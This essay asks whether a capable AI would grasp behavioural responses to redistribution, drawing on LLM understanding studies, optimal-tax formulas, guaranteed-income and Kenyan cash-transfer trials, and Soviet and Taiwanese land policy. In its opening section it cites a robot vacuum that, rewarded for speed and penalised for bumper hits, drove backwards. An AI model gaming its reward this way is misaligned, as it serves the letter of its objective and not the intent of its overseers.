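# Would a capable AI understand why redistribution policies succeed or fail?

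## What the question asks and what would count as understanding

Redistribution is any policy that moves income, wealth or goods from some people to others, such as cash benefits, progressive taxes, land reform or collectivisation. Some of these policies have done what their designers wanted and others have failed badly, partly because of how people respond when the rules change. People who think about AI safety ask whether a capable AI would understand how those responses affect a policy's outcome, or would know only how the policy is written.

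Suppose a government asks an AI to make the country's incomes more equal. The AI proposes to guarantee every adult 1,000 a month, reduce that payment by 60 for every 100 the person earns, and pay for the scheme with a 20 per cent tax on earnings. It applies these rules to last year's tax records. The budget balances, the gap between rich and poor narrows, and an economist who checks the arithmetic finds no mistake.

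But last year's records show what people earned under last year's rules. Take a shop assistant on 1,000 a month. Under the plan she keeps 400 of the guarantee and pays 200 in tax, which leaves her with 1,200, compared with 1,000 if she stays at home. Her effective marginal tax rate (the share of extra earnings lost to taxes and withdrawn benefits combined) is 80 per cent. She may keep working anyway, because she likes the job or hopes to run the shop one day, or she may cut her hours, quit, or ask the owner to pay her in cash. Each assistant who stops work costs the budget 800 a month. A surgeon may work as hard as ever but route the income through a company. For the plan to work, its author has to know roughly how many people will do each of these things, and how much of it the tax office can detect.

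An incentive is anything that gives a person a reason to take or avoid an action. Money is the obvious example, but pride and the fear of getting caught are incentives too. A behavioural response is a change in what people do because a policy changed their incentives. A treatment effect is the difference between an outcome under a policy and what the outcome would have been without it. For example, if employment falls by two points in the plan's first year, but a recession would have caused the same fall without the plan, the plan's treatment effect on employment is zero.

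The AI in the story is most likely a large language model (LLM), a system trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Nearly all the evidence concerns systems of this kind. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what the people it serves intend. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* illustrates how this can fail with a programmer who wanted his robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture. He rewarded it for speed and penalised it whenever the front bumper hit something, so it started driving backwards. In the story, both the government's instruction to the AI and the AI's rules for shop assistants and surgeons can go wrong in this way.

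### Two opposite intuitions

On one view, a capable AI will miss what the shop assistant does. An AI that reasons from general principles can accept the case for equality without ever having dealt with a claimant. But how people respond to a benefit rule varies from place to place and is often partly secret. People who take cash in hand seldom write about it, so text may be a poor place to learn about them.

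The opposite view starts from the same text. Human writing contains many examples of people working around rules, in tax guides, court reports and forum threads where claimants calculate how many hours they can work before they lose money. On this view, a system able to draft a national budget would very likely have learned about the shop assistant's problem from such writing. It also doesn't matter, on this view, that the system only imitates human thought. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that imitating the steps people take to think through a problem is itself reasoning, because it can produce new information. The Quanta Magazine column raises a related doubt about the debate, in which most people picture a machine that beats humans at every mental task yet lacks common sense.

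Both views are plausible, but one piece of evidence fits neither of them well. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), researchers had LLMs stand in for real individuals and compared the answers. One task was a guessing game in which a player does best by always backing the likelier outcome. Every model did so, but only 30 per cent of the humans did. The simulated people followed the incentive more closely than real people do. A planner with that fault would overestimate how closely the shop assistant follows her own payoff, and might forecast more quitting than actually happens. So an AI can overestimate people's response to incentives as well as underestimate it, and the intuition that it would be naive about incentives covers only the underestimate.

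### What a policy does and what equality is worth

Whether the guaranteed income lowers employment, and by how much, is a question of fact, but no experiment can settle whether a narrower gap between rich and poor is worth some lost employment, because that depends on values. An AI that recommends the plan may have misjudged how the shop assistant would respond, or it may have predicted her response correctly and decided that the narrower gap justified the lost work. Only the misjudgement is a failure of understanding. Asking the AI for its forecast separately from its recommendation would show which happened.

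When people disagree about a policy, an observer can easily mistake different assumptions or preferences for ignorance. Chicago Booth's *Economists versus everyone else* describes a survey on climate policy. Nearly all economists agree that a carbon tax is likely to cost consumers less than fuel efficiency standards for cars. Only one in four members of the public agreed, and just 3 percent of those surveyed changed their minds on hearing what the experts thought. But 70 percent of respondents expected the standards to push up car prices, so most knew the policy had a cost. They made different assumptions from the economists, and apparently preferred more expensive cars to more expensive petrol.

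The word "failure" also needs a definition. If a benefit halves child poverty but reduces employment by one per cent, it has succeeded if its aim was to reduce poverty, but failed if its aim was to raise employment. We can test a claim that a policy failed only after the speaker has named the outcome and what the policy is being compared with.

### Five abilities

"Understanding" is too vague to test, so it helps to break it into things a system can visibly do. The five below all concern the same guaranteed income.

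| Ability | What it looks like here | Where it is tested |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting the standard account | Stating that withdrawing a benefit as earnings rise can discourage work | The Potemkin study, below |
| Explaining the mechanism | Deriving the shop assistant's 80 per cent rate and tracing what she and her employer could gain by acting on it | The Potemkin study, in part |
| Predicting the direction of an effect in a new setting (sign prediction) | Saying whether employment would rise, fall or stay put if another country adopted the plan | "Testing whether an AI predicts the direction of a policy's effect" |
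| Predicting the size of an effect | Saying whether 5 or 50 in every 100 shop assistants would stop work | "Testing whether an AI predicts how people respond" and "Testing policies in simulated economies" |
| Acting on the knowledge | Changing the withdrawal rate, or warning the government, when nobody has asked about incentives | "Checking whether the AI acts on what it knows" |

Recitation is weak evidence of understanding because it may require only familiarity with the words. Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* describes a common-sense test built on pairs of sentences. In one pair, swapping "repaired" for "removed" changes the right answer. The designers meant the test to require knowledge of the world, but a model could do well on it by having seen far more text about repairing roofs than about repairing trees.

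That is why the prediction has to concern a new setting. Knowing the mechanism is also not enough to tell whether the plan will raise or lower employment, because that depends on what benefits existed before. If the country had none, the guarantee gives the shop assistant both the means and a reason to work less. If the guarantee replaces an older benefit that people lost unit for unit as they earned, the effective rate drops from 100 per cent or more to 80, and some people who stayed at home may take a job.

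Whether the plan can continue often depends on the size of the effect. With a million such assistants, 5 in 100 leaving work costs 40 million a month, and 50 in 100 costs 400 million. The effect has the same direction in both cases, but only the larger one is likely to make the plan unaffordable.

Acting on this knowledge is separate from the rest. An AI could forecast all of this when asked and still hand over the original plan if nobody raises the issue, either because it never made the connection or because it can know something without caring about it, as one side of a later dispute argues.

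An AI could have one of these abilities without the others. For example, a forecaster who predicts that every benefit will reduce work will often get the direction right but could not explain a single case. Human experts also get direction and size wrong, so on those an AI should be judged against the experts' error rate, not against perfection.

### When explaining and applying come apart

The best-known evidence that an LLM can explain an idea but fail to use it comes from Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They begin by arguing that an exam can test people's understanding with only a handful of the thousands of possible questions because people misunderstand things in a few regular ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

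In their framework, an interpretation of a concept is a function $f$ that marks each possible example as valid or invalid, and $f^*$ is the correct interpretation. A keystone is a minimal set of questions such that any human interpretation that matches $f^*$ on those questions matches it everywhere. An LLM has "potemkin understanding", named after the legendary fake villages, when it matches $f^*$ on the whole keystone but differs from it elsewhere. If LLMs can do that, passing an exam written for people is little evidence that they understand the concept.

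To measure it, the team chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They had seven models define each one, and treated a correct definition as the keystone. The models defined 94.2 per cent correctly. For each concept a model had defined correctly, the team then tested whether it could classify an example as fitting the concept or not, produce an example under constraints, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit.

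The published failure rates are 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The generating and editing figures are plain error rates. For classifying, the team doubled the error rate so that random guessing, which would get half of the questions wrong, would score 1. The models misclassified about 28 per cent of examples.

Game theory is the part closest to redistribution, since it deals with what people do when their payoffs depend on one another's choices. Two models, Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL, failed every generation task there, while Claude 3.5 failed 22 per cent. Each figure is based on at most nine answers. Some of the tasks were also fiddly. One asked for a three-by-three payoff table with no repeated payoffs and an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (outcomes where nobody can gain without someone else losing). A student who can define Pareto optimality might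 well get that wrong. On psychological biases, by contrast, most models wrote good examples of a bias but did badly at spotting biases in Reddit posts, where the right answer was the majority view of three psychologists.

A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, disputes the keystone assumption. It argues that students often memorise definitions and pass exams without understanding, so people too can define a concept correctly and then get an example wrong. The post also objects to the doubling and to the lack of a human baseline. The first objection goes too far, because the post halves all three rates when Mancoridis and colleagues had doubled only the one for classification. The second holds, because the paper gives examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would supposedly not make, but doesn't measure how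 often people make them.

There is some evidence on whether trained people can apply basic concepts from their own field. Ferraro and Taylor (2005), in *Do Economists Recognize an Opportunity Cost When They See One?*, put a question adapted from an introductory textbook to 199 economists and doctoral students at the profession's main annual conference. You have a free ticket to hear Eric Clapton. Bob Dylan is playing the same night, his tickets cost 40 dollars, and you would pay up to 50 to hear him. What is the opportunity cost of seeing Clapton? The answer is 10 dollars, the net benefit you give up. Only 21.6 per cent chose it, slightly fewer than would have by guessing, and it was the least popular of the four options. Those who had taught introductory economics did little better, at 22.5 per cent. Some colleagues protested that 50 dollars is the "gross" opportunity cost, but that doesn't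 explain why half the sample chose 40 dollars or zero. Ferraro and Taylor did not ask anyone to define the term, so the survey isn't directly comparable to the LLM study, but it makes it hard to believe that trained people can apply every concept they can state.

A failed test may also understate what a system can do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) borrows a distinction from cognitive science between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, how well that capacity is shown on one occasion. A child can fail a test about other people's beliefs because the wording confuses her. Human subjects also often get instructions and practice trials, while models get only the question.

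The study's headline numbers can't be taken to describe current systems, because its seven models date from 2024 and the first weeks of 2025 and their makers have long since replaced them. Only one of the seven, DeepSeek-R1, was a reasoning model, the type that works through intermediate steps before answering. In a side experiment where models produced examples and later judged them, the reasoning models contradicted themselves far less. o3-mini did so about 2 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for GPT-4o.

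Somewhat newer models show a similar gap. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), which the team later extended to newer models, contains 1,147 two-sentence stories in which somebody lacks a crucial fact. In one, a can of crisps has gone mouldy, and Mary picks it up and walks to the till. The model is asked whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay or complain, and, if she pays, whether that was reasonable. GPT-5, released in August 2025, answered the knowledge question correctly 98.5 per cent of the time. It predicted behaviour correctly in 64.4 per cent of cases and judged it correctly in 40.0 per cent, where guessing would score 50. The team reports that people are more consistent across the three questions.

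An AI that has the full benefit rulebook may make a mistake similar to Mary's, by overlooking that a claimant has not read the rules. People respond to the rules they know about, so a claimant who has never heard of the 60 per cent withdrawal cannot react to it.

A simple reminder closes part of this gap. When Gu and colleagues reminded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its own answer about what the character knew, its predictions of behaviour rose from 67.0 to 96.9 per cent correct. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) found the same effect in three small open models. With a reminder, the predictions of one of them, Llama-3.1-8B, rose from 28.9 to 63.2 per cent correct. Worked examples helped its predictions about as much, but its judgements of whether the behaviour was reasonable got worse, falling from 26.2 to 14.0 per cent. In many of these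 cases, the model could make the right prediction but did so only after someone drew its attention to the relevant fact. A government that asks for a plan to equalise incomes may not know which fact the model needs to be reminded of.

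## Establishing the facts: when redistribution works and when it fails

Judging an AI's forecast for the guaranteed income requires knowing what similar policies have done. Economists have theories about where redistribution loses money and whom it discourages. For some policies, they also have experiments in which recipients were chosen at random, and the results have confirmed some of the theories and contradicted others.

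### Where the money goes missing

The economist Arthur Okun (1975), in *Equality and Efficiency*, compared redistribution to carrying money from rich to poor in a leaky bucket. In his example, quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Okun's leaky-bucket experiment*, a new tax takes an average of 4,000 dollars a family from the richest 5 per cent of American families to give to the poorest fifth, whose after-tax incomes averaged about 5,000 dollars in 1974. There are four poor families for every rich one, so each would get 1,000 dollars if nothing leaked, or 900 if 10 per cent did. Okun asked his readers how much leakage they would accept before rejecting the transfer, and set his own limit for this example at 60 per cent.

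Where to stop is a matter of values, but how much the bucket really leaks depends on where the holes are.

Benefit withdrawal is one hole. Suppose the shop assistant receives one benefit for her rent and another for her children, and each shrinks by 40 cents for every extra dollar she earns. She also pays 15 cents in tax, so she keeps 5 cents of the dollar and her effective marginal tax rate is 95 per cent. Nobody chose that rate. Two departments each withdrew their own benefit at 40 per cent, which may have looked moderate, and neither had to consider the total.

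Withdrawing benefits more slowly leaves more money with people who work, but it also extends the benefits to people further up the income scale, and somebody has to pay for that. A slower rate is therefore not necessarily better. *Derivations of Optimal Tax Formulas* (Diamond and Saez, 2011) works out the best rate under two assumptions about how people respond.

In one model, a government that raises the benefit and withdraws it faster helps the people with no earnings, at the price of some low-paid workers giving up their jobs. The best withdrawal rate is

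$$\tau_1 = \frac{g_0 - 1}{g_0 - 1 + e_0}$$

Here $g_0$ is the value society puts on an extra dollar for someone out of work, compared with a dollar of public money. The elasticity $e_0$ is the percentage by which the number of people out of work rises when the share of earnings that workers keep falls by 1 per cent. With $g_0 = 3$ and $e_0 = 0.5$, the best rate is 80 per cent, the same rate the shop assistant faces under the guaranteed-income plan.

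In the other model, low earners decide only whether to work, not how hard. If society values an extra dollar for low-paid workers more than a dollar of government revenue, the best rate is below zero, so the government should top up their wages. An AI could therefore recommend either a very high withdrawal rate or a wage subsidy on sound theoretical grounds. To choose between them, it has to know how people in the country actually respond.

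The surgeon can legally avoid tax by routing income through a company, or illegally evade it by hiding income. He can also move abroad, in which case the treasury loses all the tax he used to pay. Suppose 25 surgeons each pay 120,000 a year and a tax rise would take another 5,000 from each. If one leaves, the extra 120,000 from the remaining 24 only replaces the 120,000 he used to pay, so the tax rise raises nothing. A government can reduce these responses by taxing company profits at the same rate as salaries, or by taxing citizens who live abroad, as the United States does.

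Price controls also redistribute: a cap on the price of bread moves money from bakers to their customers. Suppose bakers sell 1,000 loaves a day at 2 dollars, and the government caps the price at 1 dollar. Bakers who can't cover their costs at that price stop baking, so output falls to 700 loaves, while customers now want 1,300. Customers who get a loaf at the capped price save a dollar, and the rest go without or pay 3 dollars on the black market. The cap also hides how scarce bread has become, a problem central to the socialist calculation debate, which the next section covers. But the prediction depends on competition. Where one large employer keeps wages down by hiring fewer people than it profitably could, a minimum wage, also a price control, can raise both pay and employment.

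Collective ownership changes the reward for effort. If 100 households share a farm's harvest equally, a household that grows an extra 100 kilos of grain keeps only one kilo of it, as if it faced a 99 per cent tax. Small groups can often overcome this problem because neighbours notice who is working and who isn't. Overcoming it is much harder on a farm with hundreds of members and a manager who answers to a ministry.

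The last kind of loss occurs before the money reaches anybody. An official who decides which households count as poor can sell places on the list. Large farmers can lobby for a subsidy paid by the hectare, which gives the most to whoever already has the most land. Economists call this capture. A planner who had modelled the shop assistant and the surgeon perfectly would still miss it, because it comes from the incentives of the people who run the programme.

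### How high a top tax rate can go

Economists have a formula for taxes on high earners. Suppose the top rate applies to income above 400,000 dollars, and people above that threshold earn 1.2 million dollars on average, which is roughly what the figures were for the top 1 per cent of American taxpayers in 2007. If nobody changes their behaviour, raising the rate by one percentage point brings in an average of 8,000 dollars per person, or 1 per cent of the 800,000 dollars above the threshold.

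People report less income when tax rates rise. The elasticity of taxable income, $e$, is the percentage by which reported income falls when the share that people keep of an extra dollar falls by 1 per cent. If $e = 0.25$ and the tax rate starts at 50 per cent, raising it by one point cuts the share they keep from 50 cents to 49, a fall of 2 per cent. They then report 0.5 per cent less income, or 6,000 dollars. The government loses half of that in tax but still gains 5,000 dollars overall.

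At a rate of 73 per cent, one more point cuts the share they keep from 27 cents to 26, a fall of 3.7 per cent. Reported income drops by about 11,000 dollars, and the tax lost on that cancels the gain of 8,000. Beyond this point a higher rate brings in less money. In general, the rate that raises the most revenue is

$$\tau^* = \frac{1}{1 + a e}$$

as Diamond and Saez give it. The number $a$ describes how thick the top of the income distribution is. It equals the average income above the line divided by the gap between that average and the line, which here is 1.2 million over 800,000, or 1.5. The further the richest pull away from the line, the lower $a$ is and the higher the best rate.

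With $a = 1.5$, an elasticity of 0.25 gives a top rate of about 73 per cent, and an elasticity of 1 gives 40 per cent. Two economists who agree on the formula can therefore differ by more than 30 points on the best rate if they disagree about $e$. The law partly determines $e$, because $e$ reflects the surgeon's use of his company as well as his working hours. If the government closes that route, $e$ falls and the best rate rises. This top rate also includes every tax on the extra dollar, such as payroll and sales taxes, so comparing it directly with a country's top income tax rate is a mistake. The same elasticity matters when researchers let an AI design the taxes of a simulated economy, which a later section describes.

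Some economists think the formula leaves out the main cost. Jones, an economist at Stanford, studies an economy that grows because people have new ideas, and in which a successful idea earns its inventor a top income. He means ideas like Walmart's business methods or the creation of Uber, which no research subsidy could have targeted precisely. If a high top rate discourages people from trying, there are fewer new ideas and everyone earns less, including the shop assistant. Jones finds that this sharply limits how high the top rate should go, even for a government that only wants revenue. Economists usually estimate $e$ from the tax returns of the people whose rate changed. This method could easily miss the effect, because most of the loss would be income that other people never earned.

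Maximising revenue from top earners is also the right aim only if their own loss counts for nothing. Let $g$ be the value society puts on an extra dollar for a top earner, again compared with a dollar of public money. The formula becomes

$$\tau = \frac{1 - g}{1 - g + a e}$$

With $g = 0$, the best rate is again 73 per cent. With the same elasticity, it falls to 57 per cent at $g = 0.5$ and to zero at $g = 1$. An examiner can check an AI's estimate of $e$ against the evidence, but not its choice of $g$, which is a value judgement.

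### What a dollar of public money buys

Okun meant his bucket to provoke thought, but economists have since found ways to estimate the leak. Equitable Growth's *Calculating the leak in Okun's bucket* describes a widely used measure, the marginal value of public funds (MVPF), which divides what a policy is worth to the people it helps by its net cost to the government, including all later changes in taxes and benefits.

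Suppose a government hands out 100 dollars, which the recipients value at 100. They work slightly less and pay 4 dollars less in tax, so the net cost is 104 and the MVPF is 100/104, or about 0.96. Now suppose it spends 100 dollars on schooling that families also value at 100. The pupils later earn more and pay an extra 60 dollars in tax, so the net cost is 40 and the MVPF is 2.5. If the extra tax came to 100 dollars, the net cost would be zero and economists would call the MVPF infinite.

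*A Unified Welfare Analysis of Government Policies* (Hendren and Sprung-Keyser, 2020) calculated the marginal value of public funds (MVPF) for 133 American policy changes spanning half a century. The MVPF varied most with the age of the people a policy helped. Spending on the health and education of poor children had an average MVPF above 5, and much of it paid for itself. Three of four large expansions of children's health insurance repaid their whole cost, and the four returned an average of $1.78 to the government per dollar spent, because the children later paid more tax and claimed fewer benefits.

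Policies for adults mostly scored between 0.5 and 2. Housing vouchers and food stamps ranged from 0.65 to 1.04, and tax credits and cash welfare for poor households from below zero to 1.20. These scores were lower because many of the programmes led people to earn less. There were exceptions. Job training for young people did poorly, as did college subsidies that didn't get more students through college. Helping families leave high-poverty public housing did well, because their children went on to earn much more.

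High MVPFs need careful reading because the measure divides a policy's benefits by its net cost, so when that cost is small, a slight change in it can move the figure a lot. The Perry Preschool, an early-education programme, has an MVPF of roughly 44, and the government recovered 92 per cent of what it spent. If the government had recovered 96 per cent, the MVPF would have doubled to about 88, though the children's lives would hardly have differed. Many of the individual estimates are also imprecise, so Hendren and Sprung-Keyser put more weight on averages across groups of similar policies.

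The same study also supports economists who worry about incentives. Cuts in top tax rates had MVPFs from 1.16 to infinity. For the 1981 cut, from 70 to 50 per cent, the central estimate is infinite, which would mean that the old rate was so high that lowering it cost the government nothing. But that estimate is so uncertain that its range includes 1 as well as infinity. In the top-rate formula, if $a$ is 1.5, 70 per cent is above the revenue-maximising rate when $e$ is above about 0.29, which is only slightly more than the 0.25 that gives 73 per cent.

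Comparing the MVPF of a benefit with that of the tax that funds it gives the total leak in Okun's bucket. Suppose raising a dollar from top earners costs them $1.50, and spending that dollar on poor adults gives them 96 cents' worth of help. The poor then gain 36 per cent less than the rich lose. Okun would have accepted that leak, but a reader whose limit is 10 per cent would not.

García and Heckman (2022), in *Three Criteria for Evaluating Social Programs*, object that the MVPF takes the total budget as given and ignores the social cost of raising it. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser (2022), in *The Advantages of the MVPF*, defend the measure. Pairing each programme with a tax, as in the calculation above, includes that cost. The objection still applies when someone cites a programme's MVPF alone as proof that it is worthwhile.

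### What happened when people got cash

Most of those estimates come from policies that changed several things at once. A simpler test is to give people money without reducing the payment as they earn more. They keep the same share of each extra dollar they earn as before, but they may still work less, because people with more money can afford more free time. Economists call this an income effect.

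Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues studied cash payments in Texas and Illinois in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024, revised January 2026). Two non-profit organisations paid 1,000 people 1,000 dollars a month for three years from November 2020, and a comparison group of 2,000 got 50 dollars a month. People were assigned to the two groups at random. All had low incomes and were between 21 and 40 when they applied. Their household income averaged about 29,900 dollars a year, so the larger payment raised it by 40 per cent.

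Employment among those who got the larger payment fell by 4.1 percentage points compared with the others, and they worked one to two fewer hours a week. Their partners cut back by about as much. For each dollar a household received, its income from other sources fell by about 28 cents. People spent most of the time they gained on leisure. They did not find better jobs, and the number who completed degrees did not rise significantly. Their sense of wellbeing improved in the first year and then returned to the comparison group's level.

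These results give both sides some support. The payments clearly reduced work, both by participants and by their partners. But tax revenue fell by only about 4 cents per dollar paid out, because people on low incomes pay little tax, so the MVPF is close to 1. Vivalt and colleagues also point out that the participants chose the extra free time and evidently valued it. If the country had no benefits before, the guaranteed income in the earlier example would probably reduce work by more than these payments did, since it adds an 80 per cent effective tax rate to the income effect.

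Even the size of the fall depends on the data source. Employment fell by 7 points in the records that employers file with the state, but by only 2 in the participants' own survey answers. The 4.1 figure combines the two. The records miss some contracting and other irregular work, so part of the gap may come from people who moved into jobs that employers don't report. An examiner should check which measure an AI was using before marking it wrong for answering "2 points".

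Other American pilots are consistent with this result once their size is taken into account. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, gathers 30 randomised trials with published employment results. On average, the payments raised employment by 0.8 percentage points. But in the four trials that paid at least 500 people, which together cover 55 per cent of all recipients, they lowered it by 3.2 points. Many of the smaller trials lost track of a large share of their participants, and small samples produce large errors in both directions. An AI that averaged the published findings would therefore get the direction of the effect wrong. Even the best trials took place during the pandemic or soon after and, according to the paper, may not show what a permanent national scheme would do.

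Payments that go only to people with a job, by contrast, tend to raise employment. Vivalt and colleagues note that the Earned Income Tax Credit, an American wage top-up for low earners, drew single mothers into work, though it may have led some married mothers to work less. Paycheck Plus, a similar scheme for adults without dependent children, raised employment in New York by two to three percentage points in its second and third years. In Atlanta the rise was about one point, too small to distinguish from chance. These results roughly fit the second of Diamond and Saez's models, in which people decide only whether to take a job.

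None of these trials can show what happens when a large part of a town receives money at once. Shops might raise their prices or hire more staff. Such equilibrium effects appear only after prices, wages and other people's behaviour have adjusted. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in rural western Kenya designed to measure them.

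The charity GiveDirectly gave about 1,000 dollars, or 75 per cent of a poor household's yearly spending, to each of more than 10,500 poor households. In a study covering 653 villages, the team randomly assigned zones to have either two-thirds or one-third of their villages receive transfers, then chose the villages at random within each zone. In the chosen villages, every household with a thatched roof, a sign of poverty, received the money. Because the amount of cash arriving nearby varied by chance, the team could measure the effects on people who received nothing. GiveDirectly's staff made repeated visits to check who qualified, and they sent the money by mobile phone, which left local officials few chances to take a share.

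Eighteen months after the payments began, households that had received no money were spending 13 per cent more than they otherwise would have, about the same gain as the recipients. Most of these households' extra income came from wages. The recipients did not work noticeably less. Prices rose by only 0.1 per cent on average, and by less than 1 per cent even at the peak of the payments. In the published version of the study, Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022) estimate that each dollar of transfers raised local economic activity by 2.5 dollars.

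The likely reason is that local businesses had time to spare. The average non-farm business saw 1.9 customers an hour, so a mill owner could grind more grain without buying a machine or hiring anyone. Egger and colleagues call this explanation plausible but speculative. Two other facts limit what the result can support. Donors outside the area paid for the transfers, whereas under a national scheme taxpayers would have to spend less. Paul Niehaus, one of Egger's co-authors, also co-founded GiveDirectly.

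*Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?* (Walker, Shankar and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the same villages, found a much larger benefit. It used records of more than 100,000 births. In households that received money during a pregnancy, 48 per cent fewer babies died before their first birthday, or about 19 fewer deaths per 1,000 births. Hospital deliveries rose by 45 per cent. Women in late pregnancy or with a newborn worked 24 fewer hours a week, a drop of about half. Most calculations count a reduction in work as a leak, but here it probably helped the money save lives. The effect disappeared if the last payment came before the final three months of pregnancy.

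The American trial found no comparable benefit for children. *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* (Krause, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) reports that parents who got 1,000 dollars a month spent more on their children and supervised them more closely. But Vivalt and colleagues, summarising that work, note that the children did not do substantially better at school. Some benefits could still appear later, since the child health programmes that repaid their cost took decades to do so. It is also possible that money spent on a clinic or a school does more for a child than the same money given to their parents.

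### Two governments that took land

Researchers can't run trials of the largest acts of redistribution, because they can't randomly assign countries to them. Soviet collectivisation and Taiwan's land reform, which happened within a few decades of each other, both took land from its owners by law, with very different results.

From late 1929 the Soviet government forced peasants to hand over their land, animals and tools to collective farms, and deported many of those it classed as rich. Peasants who expected to lose their animals often killed and ate them, and by 1933 the country had lost almost half its cattle. The state also took grain from the farms at very low prices. In 1931 it collected about twice as much as in 1928, from a harvest that was no larger. The famine of 1932 and 1933 killed millions of people, especially in Ukraine and Kazakhstan.

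Weak incentives explain only part of this, since shared harvests alone would not have led officials to keep collecting grain where people were already starving. But the weak incentives did lasting damage. The government later let households farm small plots for themselves, and by the 1960s these covered about 3 per cent of the farmland and produced around a quarter of farm output. These figures somewhat overstate how productive the plots were, since families used them for valuable produce such as meat and vegetables and often fed their animals from the collective's stores.

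Taiwan began in 1949 by limiting rents. Tenants had commonly paid half their harvest or more to their landlords. The new limit was 37.5 per cent of a standard harvest, which officials set in advance for each type of land. A tenant who grew more than the standard kept all the extra. In 1953 the government made landlords sell most of their land above about three hectares and sold it on to the tenants, who paid in instalments over ten years. It paid the landlords in bonds and shares in state companies, at a price many of them thought too low. Rice output rose by about a third between 1950 and 1960.

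Economists still disagree about how much of that rise came from the reform. Fertiliser, irrigation and American aid arrived in the same years, and output might have grown strongly without the reform. But the large transfer of land at least did not prevent the growth.

Both governments used force against owners, so force alone can't explain the difference. Taiwanese farmers who did extra work kept the extra rice, while on Soviet collective farms most of the extra output went to the state or to other members. Taiwan also compensated its landlords, which gave them less reason to destroy what they were about to lose. Its ruling party had recently arrived from the mainland and owned little of the island's farmland, so landlords had few allies in government. In the Philippines, landowning families sat in the legislature and weakened one land reform after another.

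### Scoring the claim that redistribution fails

Economic theory predicts failure most reliably when a policy removes nearly all the reward for extra effort or output. People could foresee without a trial that collective farms would struggle to get people to work, or that bread would run short if its price was capped. Theory is less useful when people's responses have opposing effects, or when the gain comes thirty years later, from children who benefited from the policy and now pay more tax.

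Some of the results surprised specialists. Vivalt and colleagues asked economists to predict their findings in advance. Those affiliated with the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research network, forecast the effect on work fairly well, but they expected better wages and more education and training than recipients ended up with. In Kenya, Egger and colleagues found that each dollar raised local activity by well over the 1.6 to 1.9 dollars predicted by an earlier simulation they cite. The high returns that Hendren and Sprung-Keyser found for older children also conflict with a well-known argument that the returns to investing in a child fall quickly with age.

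An examiner can use results like these to write questions with known answers, and to check how well someone would score by answering "redistribution fails" every time.

| Question | What happened | Is the slogan right? |
|---|---|---|
| Did unconditional cash reduce employment in the Texas and Illinois trial? | Yes, by about 4 points | Yes |
| Did recipients in that trial fail to find better jobs? | Yes | Yes |
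| Did the Kenyan transfers push up local prices much? | No, by 0.1 per cent | No |
| Did health insurance for poor American children cost the government money in the long run? | No, on average it returned 1.78 dollars per dollar | No |
| Did collectivisation shrink the Soviet cattle herd? | Yes, by almost half | Yes |
| Did Taiwan's rice output fall after its land reform? | No, it rose by about a third over the 1950s | No |

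Answering every question with the slogan gets three out of six right, and answering "redistribution works" would get the other three. The questions are a deliberate mix of successes and failures, so the score doesn't show how often redistribution fails overall. But one clear success refutes a general statement, and the programmes that repaid their cost are clear successes by a demanding standard. To score higher, a candidate would have to examine what people keep under each policy when they produce more, and who controls the money before it reaches them.

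## Setting a fair bar: how well anyone can predict a policy's effects

The formula for the top tax rate gives no answer without a value for the elasticity, and much of economic theory is like this. In *Economics and knowledge*, Hayek (1937) called the propositions of formal theory tautologies, meaning that they follow from their own assumptions. They describe the real world only when combined with facts about what people know and how they learn it.

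Before marking an AI down for wrongly predicting how many shop assistants would stop working, an examiner needs to know how well anyone could have predicted it.

### The socialist calculation debate

Economists argued for much of the twentieth century about an extreme version of this problem, whether a government that owned everything could know enough to run the economy.

Mises (1920), in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, argued that socialist planners could not work out whether a project was worthwhile. He accepted that people could still swap their rations, so that one cigar might come to trade for five cigarettes, and officials would learn what consumers wanted. But the state would own every mine and machine and never sell them, so they would have no prices. His example was a new railway. Suppose it would save 10,000 tonnes of coal and 50,000 hours of labour a year,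 and take 20,000 tonnes of steel to build. Without prices, nobody can add up the coal and labour and compare the total with the steel.

Counting hours of work doesn't solve this. Mises imagined two products that each require ten hours of labour in total. One takes eight hours plus two units of a raw material, the other nine hours plus one unit, and each unit takes an hour to obtain. An accountant who counts only hours will treat the products as equal, although one uses twice as much of a material that may be scarce.

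The Polish socialist Lange (1936), in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism*, replied to Mises that a country can have prices without private owners. In his scheme, a Central Planning Board sets a price for each input, say 100 for a tonne of steel. The managers of state firms must take that price as given, produce as cheaply as they can, and expand until one more unit would cost as much to make as it sells for. If firms order 1,200 tonnes and the mills offer only 1,000, the Board raises the price, and if steel piles up, the Board lowers it. By trial and error, the Board should arrive at the prices a market would have reached. Incomes could be more equal than in a market economy because nobody would receive private income from capital.

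*The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argues that such a Board would need to know about passing local circumstances, such as a machine standing idle or a cargo ship about to sail half empty. Statistics leave out these details because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place and quality. Hayek therefore wanted the "man on the spot" to make the decision, using prices to learn about conditions elsewhere. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin, the price of tin rises, and thousands of firms use less of it without knowing why. Under a cap on the price of bread, millers and bakers can no longer tell from the price that customers want more.

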